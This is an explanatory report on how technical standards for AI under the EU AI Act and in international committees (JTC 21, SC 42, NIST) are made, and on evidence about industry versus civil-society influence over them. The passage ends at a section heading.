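# Whose interests shape technical standards for AI safety and transparency

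## How AI standards are made and where they get legal force

A technical standard is a document that sets down an agreed way of making, testing or managing something, such as a screw thread, a child car seat or a factory's quality records. International committees have been writing standards for artificial intelligence since 2017. Laws and official frameworks on AI mostly state broad goals, such as acceptable risk, transparency and human oversight, and somebody then has to turn each goal into a requirement that an engineer can carry out and an inspector can check. Governments have left much of that job to standards bodies, which draft and publish standards by consensus. Companies, universities, ministries, consultancies and campaign groups all send people to the committees. Critics argue that the mix of people decides which safety properties become requirements and which stay aspirations.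 To judge that claim, one has to know who can do what at each stage of the process.

A standards committee has consensus when no important party keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, so consensus does not require unanimity. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists the meanings of the verbs used in standards: "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a committee changes "shall" to "should" in a clause on logging, a company can skip the logging and still conform to the standard.

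The European Union has relied on standards in its product law since 1985. Before then, lawmakers tried to write the technical detail into the law itself, which was slow. Under the "New Approach" of that year, legislation contains only "essential requirements" and European standards supply the rest, as the European Commission recounts in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Toys, lifts and machinery are regulated this way, and so is AI under the AI Act of 2024. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the Act's drafters modelled it on product safety rules. The EU's other digital laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, take a different approach.

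The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems, meaning those used for purposes the Act lists as risky, such as hiring or credit scoring, or as a safety component of a regulated product. Article 15, for instance, requires providers of these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, but the Act sets no figure for, say, software that ranks job applicants. Without standards, Bisconti and Galisai argue, every provider would have to devise its own way of proving adequacy, and assessors would find the evidence hard to compare across cases.

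A standard gains legal effect in the EU through citation, when the European Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Authorities then apply a presumption of conformity, presuming that a product that meets the cited standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case, according to the Commission's published answers on AI standards. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that shows compliance in some other way has to make the whole argument itself.

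### SC 42, JTC 21 and NIST

Three organisations do most of the work that matters here, and they distribute power quite differently.

The international venue for AI standards is SC 42, a subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run through their joint committee on information technology. Its members are countries, each represented by its national standards body. In 2025 it had 45 participating countries and 25 observing ones. Each participating country has one vote, whatever its size. A draft international standard passes when two thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. In each country, national experts agree on a position in a mirror committee, so someone who wants to influence SC 42 can start there, well before any international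 ballot. SC 42's standards gain legal force only if a government or the EU takes them up.

JTC 21 is the European committee for AI standards. CEN and CENELEC, two associations of Europe's national standards bodies, set it up in June 2021. CENELEC covers electrical technology, and CEN covers most other fields. The Danish standards body runs the committee's secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC. People from organisations in more than 20 countries take part, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), slides that the secretariat prepared for national officials.

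National delegations vote in JTC 21, but experts write the standards, in five working groups. One group advises on strategy, and the others deal with operational aspects, engineering, foundational and societal questions, and cybersecurity. Experts apply to join through a national standards body, but they formally contribute in a personal capacity and not as delegates of a country or an employer. Each working group has a convenor, who runs it and judges when it has reached consensus. An editor holds the draft text. Convenors and editors have a good deal of discretion, though their posts carry no extra vote.

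Four stakeholder organisations also take part but have no vote: ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, ETUC for workers and SBS for small firms. The EU pays for much of their standards work. According to the European Commission, their average yearly grants across all subjects, not only AI, are €1.65 million for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. In JTC 21, ANEC has experts in every working group and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, while ECOS appears mostly to watch. SBS convenes the working group on operational aspects, which drafts three central AI Act standards, on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. SBS runs this drafting without a vote on the results, so voting rights are evidently a poor measure of influence here.

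The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency inside the Department of Commerce, publishes voluntary frameworks and guidance on AI. Agency staff write the documents. They typically ask the public for information, release a draft, hold workshops and take written comments before publishing a final version. Anyone may comment, but nobody outside the agency has a vote. NIST does not need consensus and can reject every comment it receives. Because it answers to the administration in office, a change of government can directly affect its documents. The private American National Standards Institute, not NIST, holds the American seat in SC 42 and runs the committee's secretariat.

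### From a request to the Official Journal

A European standard can begin in several ways, but a harmonised standard, the kind that can give a presumption of conformity, begins with a standardisation request. Only the Commission can issue one, and it does so to formally ask for standards that support a law. For AI, it first consulted the European standards bodies, the four funded organisations and the European AI Board, where member states sit. A committee of member states gave its opinion on the text. CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, could then have refused the request, because EU law makes every request subject to their acceptance.

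After acceptance, the working groups write the drafts. Seven European Commission officials have registered as observers and counsellors in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They attend meetings, explain the law and warn when a draft is likely to be rejected, but they neither write nor vote. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it is "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance". That is procedurally correct, but it probably understates the Commission's influence, because a drafting group will find it hard to ignore advice from the office that later decides on citation. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI Act drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and how JTC 21 had structured and scoped them.

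The next stage is the public enquiry, the only one at which outsiders can see and comment on a full draft. Each national standards body runs the enquiry in its own country. Any interested party may comment, so a patients' charity in Lisbon would send its objections to the Portuguese body. The national bodies then submit comments and vote on the draft. They also filter the comments they receive. In its slides for the Council of the EU, the JTC 21 secretariat asked them to make sure that comments reflect national consensus and are of high quality. This is sensible given how much text the committee has to handle, but it means that an objection that persuades nobody in the national mirror committee may go no further.

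The working group then revises the draft, and the national bodies approve or reject the final text in a formal vote. Unlike in SC 42, larger countries' votes carry more weight, so a few large members can together block a standard. If the vote succeeds, every member of CEN and CENELEC, including those that voted against, must adopt the standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standard. For the delayed AI standards, however, a positive enquiry makes the formal vote unnecessary, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

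The finished standard goes back to the Commission for assessment. Each harmonised standard has an Annex Z, a table that links its clauses to the articles of the law they are meant to satisfy, and the assessors check whether those links are correct. For AI, the Commission has decided to use its own staff, with help from its Joint Research Centre. Bisconti and Galisai instead describe the assessors as independent consultants appointed by the Commission, which has been common practice for other products. The staff work from a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under its criteria, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product and its properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. The last criterion fits poorly with a standard on quality management, which is largely about the company.

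The Commission can veto a standard at this point by declining to cite it if it finds the standard inadequate. It can then write common specifications, which are technical rules it adopts itself when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so for AI at that stage but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. Refusing to cite a standard would leave companies with the legal duty but without the agreed method of meeting it, and this becomes more awkward as the deadline approaches.

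After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can still lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. Companies and campaign groups have no such right. Their formal opportunities come earlier, when they can help draft the standard if a national body admits them, or comment during the enquiry if not.

### The priority of international standards

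JTC 21 builds on existing international work through two agreements between the European and international standards bodies. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 links CEN with ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 links CENELEC with the IEC. Both give priority to international standards where they are sufficient. Under the Vienna Agreement, CEN and ISO decide which of them leads a project and then vote in parallel, so a single text can become an ISO standard and a European one at the same time. Under the Frankfurt Agreement, CENELEC normally offers new work to the IEC before starting it in Europe, and votes in parallel on the IEC's drafts.

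For AI, this means that SC 42 supplies standards to JTC 21, which has the task of identifying and adopting suitable international ones. Several supporting documents for the AI Act have come this way, including drafts on system logging (prEN ISO/IEC 24970) and evaluating language-processing systems (prEN ISO/IEC 23282). As a result, the United States, China and Japan can vote in SC 42 on texts that may later become European standards and carry legal weight in the EU, even though they have no vote in JTC 21.

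The Commission's 2025 request allows harmonised standards to rest wholly or partly on ISO or IEC texts only where those texts are compatible with the AI Act's purpose, definitions and obligations, and with the Union's values. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing an organisation's AI work that had seemed to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall aim. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which may well be uncertainty about the organisation's own objectives. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could manage the first kind of risk very well and neglect the second, so JTC 21 had to write a new standard.

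### What the Commission ordered

The European Commission has issued two standardisation requests. The first, known as M/593, came in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. The second, M/613, is the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It legally repealed and replaced the first, although CEN and CENELEC describe it as an amendment. The Commission said it replaced the first request because the text had to match the final Act and the standards bodies had reported significant delays.

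Sources conflict on the new deadline. The decision gives 31 August 2025, barely ten weeks after it was dated, but the JTC 21 secretariat told national officials in September 2025 that the deadline was August 2026. The later date is more plausible, since the Commission wanted to give the committees more time and the request runs until 28 February 2027.

The request covers Article 9 of the Act, on risk management. It names Articles 9 to 15, and a separate paragraph calls for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 9. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission wrongly summarised the request as covering Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, which leaves out Article 9. If the request had omitted risk management, the scheme would have had a large gap, because much of the rest depends on a provider having identified the risks first.

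The table lists the request's ten items, each with its article and the JTC 21 document that mainly addresses it. The document numbers come from *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance study based on the January 2026 drafts. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Article | What the standard has to specify | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
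| Risk management | 9 | A continuous process for finding and reducing risks over the system's whole life | prEN 18228 |
| Datasets | 10 | Governance and quality of the data used to build the system, including bias | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 |
| Record keeping | 12 | Automatic logs of what the system does | prEN 18229-1, prEN ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Transparency | 13 | Information that the provider gives to the organisations using the system | prEN 18229-1 |
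| Human oversight | 14 | Means for people to supervise the system and step in | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy | 15 | How to choose, measure and declare how well the system does its task | prEN 18229-2 |
| Robustness | 15 | Resistance to errors, faults and inconsistencies | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Protection against attacks, including attacks specific to AI | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | 17 | The provider's internal procedures, including monitoring after sale | EN 18286 |
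| Conformity assessment | 43 | How a provider or an outside body checks compliance | Framework standard in preparation |

The Commission's request for standards has no separate item for technical documentation, the subject of Article 11. The Commission wants the other standards to cover it, especially the one on quality management. The request does not cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A voluntary code of practice covers those models.

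Some of the general conditions in the request affect what committees can leave out. Where possible, a standard must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". CEN and CENELEC must gather expertise on fundamental rights and data protection, and report every three months on how they have involved small firms and societal groups. If a standard covers only part of a legal requirement, its Annex Z must list what is missing. The standards must also reflect the "state of the art", which the European Commission defines as what practitioners already accept as good practice. This does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. Many AI safety tests are themselves recent research, so the definition gives a cautious drafter a defensible reason to leave a test out.

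### Where the standards stand in December 2026

EN 18286, on quality management, is one of the main standards and has completed the whole process from request to citation in the Official Journal. It entered public enquiry in late 2025 and finished it in January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At the end of that month, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication as the first standard in support of the Act. The Commission's decision to cite it, Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, took effect on 14 October. The process took almost three and a half years from the first request to citation, but only three months of that came after adoption.

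The rest are behind schedule. Early in 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, the drafts on risk management, the two-part trustworthiness framework (18229-1 and 18229-2), cybersecurity, datasets and bias had not yet entered public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC aimed to make the delayed standards available by the last quarter of the year. As of early December, EN 18286 appears to be the only one of the main documents they have published, and the only one the Commission has cited. A provider can therefore rely on a cited standard for how it organises its company, but not yet for how it keeps a human in control of the system or tests the system's accuracy. The JTC 21 secretariat blames the delays on the technical difficulty of writing standards that are the first of their kind, the time consensus takes, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard before.

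Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the duties were due to apply, and its recitals cite the late standards as a reason for the change. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in the uses that the Act lists as risky, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery or medical devices, the date moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The standardisation request expires at the end of February 2027, nine months before the first of these dates. If any of the drafts are still open then, the Commission will have to extend the request or issue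 a third one.

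## Counts of who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the people in JTC 21, the committee still drafting the AI Act standards, so outsiders have to piece together whom those people work for. The most detailed attempt is *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group identified 143 people involved in the committee.

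| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The 29 people in the last row are those left after subtracting the other four rows from the total. They presumably include civil servants and staff of national standards bodies. Corporations and consultancies account for 78 of the 143 people, or 55%, and the group bases its claim that industry dominates the committee largely on this figure.

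The group also argues that a few very large technology companies dominate, but its counts give this claim less support. It found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, which is about 15 people, or 10% of the sample. Another eleven had previously worked for one of those five companies, which would raise the share to roughly 18% if nobody appears twice. Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm also had people there. But more than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, in fields including telecoms and medical devices. Most of these companies had one person each, and a few, such as Philips and the testing firm DEKRA, had two. The largest companies do stand out for sending several people, but the counts don't show whether those people dominate the meetings. The group's evidence on that comes from interviews.

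Corporate Europe Observatory built the list by searching LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21". It added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and a few more whom it found through online profiles for talks and conferences. Several insiders said the list looked accurate, but the group could not confirm every person's membership. It acknowledges that some members do not mention the committee online, but sees "no reason to assume a bias in the self-reporting".

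A LinkedIn search may overstate the share of consultants on a committee and understate the share of officials. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act can win clients by advertising a place on the committee that writes its standards, while a ministry official has much less to gain. But if a company tells its staff to be discreet, the search would undercount them, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

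### The national mirror committees

A few national standards bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees, which avoids the LinkedIn problem. Corporate Europe Observatory went through three of these lists. Kroet's Euronews article on the results, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, gives the corporate share as 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands.

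Civil society has very few members on these committees. It makes up 4% of the French committee, compared with 18% for academics and researchers. Two of the British committee's 89 members come from civil society, and one in five is an academic. The Dutch committee includes more branches of Philips than civil society organisations, and industry holds 30 of its 52 places.

These figures are the best support for the 55% estimate, because they come from official lists and give a result close to it. However, they cover only three countries, and bodies that publish their membership may differ from those that do not. One would also expect fewer civil society members in a national committee than in JTC 21, because national bodies charge membership fees, while the EU pays for ANEC and ETUC to take part at European level. Still, the national committees control the votes, so a civil society share of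 2% to 4% there may matter more than 9% in JTC 21.

### The committee's own questionnaire

On 14 March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent the committee's experts a questionnaire about who they were. According to the summary the European Commission gave the Ombudsman in February 2026, more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. In the campaign group's sample, 65 people (45%) were from outside corporations and consultancies.

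The European Commission's position had changed. Thirteen months earlier, it had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that "industry still represents the majority of participants". It had no official figures at the time.

The task group had no obvious motive to play down industry's share, since a trade unionist from ETUC chairs it and a consumer representative from ANEC recently became co-chair. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the task group presented the results to the committee in Copenhagen that November. The questionnaire covered country, gender, the interests people represent, their experience of standards work, the time they commit to it, and how well they know the AI Act and fundamental rights. The newsletter gives no figures, and the results are on an internal platform closed to outsiders.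 The only public summary of the results is one sentence from the Commission, which gives no response rate and no breakdown of the four groups it adds together.

Uneven response rates could explain the discrepancy. By the campaign group's numbers, industry members outnumber everyone else 78 to 65, a ratio of 1.2, so the others would make up most of the replies if they were more than 20% more likely to answer. For example, if 40% of industry members and 50% of everyone else responded, a committee that was 55% industry would produce a questionnaire with a slim non-industry majority. A survey about inclusiveness, sent by a group that a trade unionist chairs, could easily draw a higher response rate from non-industry members.

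Differences in labelling could produce the same result even if response rates were equal. Corporate Europe Observatory counts consultants with industry because they do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. But a self-employed consultant might well choose "independents" on the questionnaire, especially since experts take part in a personal capacity under the committee's rules. If seven of the 24 consultants counted as independents, the non-industry share of the sample would rise from 65 to 72 of 143, a majority. If all 24 did, it would reach 62%.

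Neither way of classing consultants is clearly right. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people in JTC 21, and it is reasonable to suspect that these people represent their clients' interests. There is less reason to suspect this of someone who advises hospitals on ethics and has a public grant that pays for their travel. The Commission funds such people through a scheme called StandICT.eu.

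Small firms are similarly hard to classify. ETUC's account of the Copenhagen meeting lists SBS, the small firms' organisation, as part of civil society. If questionnaire respondents did the same, some people who represent businesses were counted as non-industry.

### How many members there are

The two counts may also describe different sets of people, because estimates of the committee's size run from 200 to more than 1,000. In January 2025 the European Commission counted more than 200 registered members. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the standards bodies' page on the committee, gives more than 300. Nannini and colleagues count over 1,000 experts across the five working groups and the national standards bodies combined. The civil society project CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* separately lists more than 300 experts in JTC 21 and over 1,000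 specialists in the national mirror committees.

The sample of 143 and the sizes of the committees give a range for industry's share of members, assuming that all 143 are real members and that the campaign group classed them correctly. The share is lowest if none of the unidentified members come from industry, and highest if all of them do.

| Assumed size of the committee | Members not identified | Lowest possible industry share | Highest possible industry share |
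|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57 | 39% | 67.5% |
| 300 | 157 | 26% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 857 | 8% | 93.5% |

The LinkedIn count is very weak evidence about a population of 1,000. The mirror committee lists are better evidence, because most of those people sit on mirror committees and the British and Dutch lists alone cover 141 of them.

For the smaller totals the extremes are unlikely, so it is more useful to work out what would make the questionnaire right. In a committee of 200, non-industry members are a majority if no more than 21 of the 57 unidentified people (37%) come from industry. In a committee of 300, the limit is 71 of 157 (45%). Both counts are therefore correct for the larger committee if industry makes up 55% of the members who are visible on LinkedIn and 45% of those who are not. That difference is modest, and it would be expected if consultants advertise their membership more than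 officials do.

If the 143 were a random sample from a committee of 200, the margin of error would be only about four percentage points. The count is therefore weak because of how the group found its people. A reliable list of twenty randomly chosen members would improve it more than another hundred names from LinkedIn.

Industry, including consultants, probably makes up about half of JTC 21, and neither side's claim of "more than half" is secure. Corporate employees alone are more likely to be a minority. The campaign group found 54, so in a committee of 200, corporate employees would have to hold at least 47 of the 57 unidentified places to have a majority. The questionnaire is weak evidence against the finding that civil society is a small group, because its "more than half" also includes public authorities, academics and independents. The Commission's sentence would still be true even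 if consumer and worker representatives made up 9% of the committee, or 5%.

### Why there is no public list

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the committee's secretariat for a list of participants and received no reply. It attributes part of the secrecy to the standards bodies' code of conduct, which it quotes as committing participants to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The quotation omits that the clause, in CEN-CENELEC's *Code of Conduct for delegates, experts and observers*, applies only "when using information received but not included in official minutes" and only if the other person has not consented.

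The clause works much like the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard in a meeting but may not say who said it. Members can still name their own employers, as many do on LinkedIn, and CEN and CENELEC can still publish a list. Some members seem to read the clause more broadly, since one told the campaign group that the rules prevented even a discussion of who was on the committee.

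In January 2025, the European Commission cited data protection and copyright as its reasons for not sharing membership lists and minutes with the public. Copyright presumably concerns the minutes, since it is hard to see how it would protect a list of names. Data protection is a more serious reason for withholding names, but a poor one for withholding totals, such as the number of experts from industry or universities, because totals identify nobody. The Commission added that anyone interested could register with a national standards body and ask to take part, which would give them access to the list.

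Commission officials can see the membership list, but according to the European Commission, the platform shows only the national standards body that appointed each expert. In May 2025 the campaign group used the EU's access-to-documents law to ask for the experts' affiliations, and in August the responsible department replied that it held no documents containing them. The Commission had earlier said that the list includes members' contact details. A work email address usually identifies the employer, so someone with access could probably produce a rough count by employer in an afternoon. The European Ombudsman has since asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

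### SC 42

Even less is public about the membership of SC 42, although its texts feed into the European ones. Corporate Europe Observatory's findings mostly concern the committee's leading posts. In January 2025 a vice president of Huawei's research and development arm chaired the committee. Working group convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA, and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory also found the editors of seven ISO/IEC standards named in a public overview of JTC 21's projects from autumn 2024. Six of the seven editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

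Seven editors are a small sample, but convenors and editors have enough discretion that who holds these posts is probably a better indicator of influence than total membership. More than a third of the standards in the overview closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, so the editors of those texts also have some influence in Europe.

For the membership as a whole, the campaign group had to rely on a 2004 study of ISO. In that study, industry was the largest group of participants, and industry and consultants together made up half. Academics and researchers made up less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3%. The campaign group found similar proportions in JTC 21 two decades later, although with more academics and campaigners. But the 2004 study covers ISO's standards work in general and predates international work on AI standards by 13 years, so it is not evidence about SC 42 in particular.

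Corporate Europe Observatory found no newer figures, and there still seems to be no full count. The *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024), from the ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 committee itself, says that "stakeholder diversity has increased considerably" and gives regulatory, social science and economic stakeholders as examples. The remark appears in a list of general trends in standards work, without numbers.

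Some national bodies reveal a little more. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* names India's experts and, for most of them, an employer. If every participating country published a list like this, anyone could count the committee's membership. (NIST has no members at all, so the closest equivalent there is a tally of the organisations that comment on its drafts.)

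### What a headcount cannot show

India's list also shows that registered members may contribute little. The first four people it names in the working group on foundational standards had all said they would contribute. One replied to a later query and stayed on the list, two gave no further response, and the fourth asked to leave. A headcount would include all four, as one university academic, one person acting in a personal capacity, one from the non-profit Wadhwani AI and one from the software company TCS, even though three of them were doing little or nothing.

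Other standards bodies have the same problem. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) found that about 21% of member organisations at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, took part in no working group. JTC 21 had more than 300 registered experts in May 2025, but CEN-CENELEC's *AI and Standards* reports just over 100 delegates at that month's meeting in Stavanger. Experts can contribute without attending meetings, but late that year the ETUC newsletter reported that the standard on datasets still needed more contributions. The task group's questionnaire asked people how much time they commit. Those answers would be more informative than the headcount if matched to the interests people represent, but they are not public either.

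Drafting has since become more concentrated. In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. This was a sensible way to catch up, but it means that the make-up of this group matters more for those six texts than the make-up of the whole committee.

Votes do not follow headcounts either, because national bodies cast them. Microsoft's four employees are 3% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory identified, but the group reports that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position that the mirror committee agreed at home, so Microsoft does not gain three votes. The role clearly gives it more influence than its 3% share suggests, but a membership list cannot show how much more. The consensus rule can also favour a small group, because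 a single important party can hold up a text by objecting, however few people it sends.

Counts by sector also don't show that members of the same sector often want different things. DEKRA and AI developers both count as industry, but DEKRA earns money by testing and certifying other companies' products. It would probably welcome a precise requirement with a compulsory test, while a developer who has to pay for the test might prefer a recommendation. A cybersecurity company may want strict rules on attacks and have no opinion about bias. Civil society is just as mixed. 5Rights campaigns for children, ETUC speaks for workers, and Equinet represents national equality bodies, many of which are public authorities. Each has only a few people to read a dozen long drafts, so they have to choose which clauses to fight over, and they will not all choose the same ones.

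## What committee members say about how influence works

Since 2023, five research teams have interviewed people who write AI standards or expect to follow them. The interviews cover details a headcount doesn't show, such as who supplies the first draft, who can afford to keep attending and who gives up.

The earliest study is *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. It examined whether campaign groups could supply the legal and policy knowledge that standards committees lacked. For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel asked AI developers how they were preparing for the new rules. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025) examined whether standards bodies are the right organisations to govern the most advanced systems, using bias in large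 language models as a test case. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed participants for the report in which it counted 143 members.

The closest inside view comes from Gornet's (2025) doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, which draws on interviews with JTC 21 experts about how they work, what frustrates them and what they would change. Gornet had also attended the committee's working group on foundational and societal questions since June 2023, and so could see its register of 218 people and look up their employers. About three quarters came from outside government and universities, a share that includes think tanks and consumer groups as well as companies. Gornet and Herman (2024) had already published the interviews in *A peek into European standards making for AI*, so the two texts report the same study.

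| Study | Who the researchers interviewed | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | A small number of JTC 21 experts and campaigners, mostly named, plus a workshop and polls | Few people at the workshop knew enough about standards to contribute |
| Corporate Europe Observatory | More than ten people active in European AI standards, several of them anonymous | The interviewer campaigns against corporate lobbying |
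| Kilian and colleagues | 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing | Two of the three authors work for CertifAI, which sells AI testing |
| Roberts and Ziosi | 50 experts from standards bodies, rival organisations, governments and companies | The authors chose people for variety, so the answers give no percentages |
| Gornet | 16 anonymous JTC 21 experts, between April and October 2024 | Ten of the 16 had joined through the French standards body |

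The roughly one hundred interviews probably represent far fewer independent witnesses, because researchers who look for well-informed insiders will keep finding the same people. CEN-CENELEC counts more than 300 experts in JTC 21, but one of Gornet's interviewees thought only about fifteen were really active.

Gornet promised interviewees anonymity because they might hold back if named, and also withheld the names of the companies they complained about. Readers therefore can't check an accusation against the minutes of the meeting, and the accused company can't reply. Gornet also noticed that many interviewees used the interview to argue for their own positions, and that different people gave different accounts of the same events. Admissions that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as one industry expert's statement to Gornet that standards work is lobbying.

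Committee members' testimony can show that a tactic exists and which rule allows it, but not how often it succeeds or what a standard would have contained without it.

### Time and pay

One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. The 80-hour figure is probably rhetorical, since it equals two full-time jobs, but the gap is real. Gornet's interviewees reported workloads from two hours a week to a full-time job. One spent 300 hours a year on a single working group. Another, who tried to follow both JTC 21 and SC 42, had up to eleven hours of meetings a week. Some experts admitted attending two online meetings at once on two computers.

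Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented ETUC's trade unions, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that each standard takes two to ten hours of work a month, and the most when the group is settling comments on a draft. On those figures, someone with five hours a week could follow about ten standards in quiet periods but only two during the comment stage, which matters most.

Standards bodies don't pay the experts on their committees. Large companies treat the work as part of an employee's job, while university researchers have to fit it around teaching and publishing. These researchers also get no academic credit, because standards don't name their authors, and some told Gornet that they were putting their careers at risk.

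Putting in time brings influence mainly in the working group, where drafting goes on for years and the people in the meeting settle the wording. Time also matters in the national committees. Chiara Giovannini of the consumer organisation ANEC told the Ada Lovelace Institute that some of its national counterparts had missed meetings and lost their good standing under the rules, and the committees then disregarded their contributions.

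Because decisions require consensus, a participant with plenty of time can also obstruct. Several of Gornet's interviewees described experts who argued over single words or spent three hours on a paragraph until the technical people got bored and left. But a careful drafter who thinks a sentence is wrong behaves in much the same way, and the interviewees had usually lost these arguments.

### The long learning period

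One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. ISO allows 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard, so someone who joined at the start of the shortest project would still be learning when it ended. An expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that just getting the documents took nine months.

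Gornet's interviewees said that ISO, IEC, their joint committee and CEN-CENELEC each have their own vocabulary, with many acronyms and document numbers. New experts who know the subject can still have trouble with the form a document must take. One received hundreds of comments on grammar, typing errors and house style from a veteran with several decades of experience.

Committee procedure is a barrier because proposals and comments have to arrive at set stages and in a set form. A good objection that comes a month late may have no effect. *Generative AI and international standardization*, an overview of the field, says that full-time standards experts know the procedures best and so find it easier to advance their employers' agendas.

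Engineers from companies face the same learning period, and several computer scientists told Gornet that they felt out of place. But company engineers usually have a colleague who can explain things, while academics and campaigners often come alone. Experienced industry experts defended the rules as refined over many years and blamed newcomers for ignoring them, though rules that work well for people who use them every week can still keep others out.

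### Staff in several national committees

One of Gornet's interviewees presented a proposal, and within ten seconds seven people from seven countries raised their hands to object. All seven worked for the same team leader at the same company. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory almost the same story, with seven people, seven countries and one line manager. Both accounts may well come from the same witness, so they shouldn't be counted twice. But two more of Gornet's interviewees reported similar behaviour, and some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described companies placing experts in several national committees.

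A large company can make its case more than once at two steps of the procedure. In the working groups, experts speak for themselves, so several employees of one company can take part, and their shared position can look like agreement between countries. In the national mirror committees, a company with offices in ten countries can argue for the same position in all ten before any ballot takes place, while a small German firm will normally join only the German committee.

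An organization that tries to win over a national committee may meet little opposition. An officer in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write anything. Winning over a small country's committee potentially gains more in SC 42 than in JTC 21, where weighted voting gives small countries less influence.

At JTC 21's plenary meetings, members have to display their names and countries but not their employers. Most working groups had begun to ask for employers by the time of Gornet's interviews. Consultants, however, can name their own firm and leave out the client. Gornet's interviewees alleged that Chinese companies, and to a lesser extent American ones, hire consultants for this reason. If so, almost nobody outside these arrangements can confirm it.

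Roberts and Ziosi heard that countries in the Global South send much smaller delegations to international meetings and often abstain because they haven't been able to follow the work. Abstentions make SC 42's two-thirds threshold easier to reach. If 15 of the 45 participating countries abstain, approval takes 20 votes instead of 30. A fairly small group of active countries can therefore decide the outcome, even when membership is wide.

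### First drafts, editors and convenors

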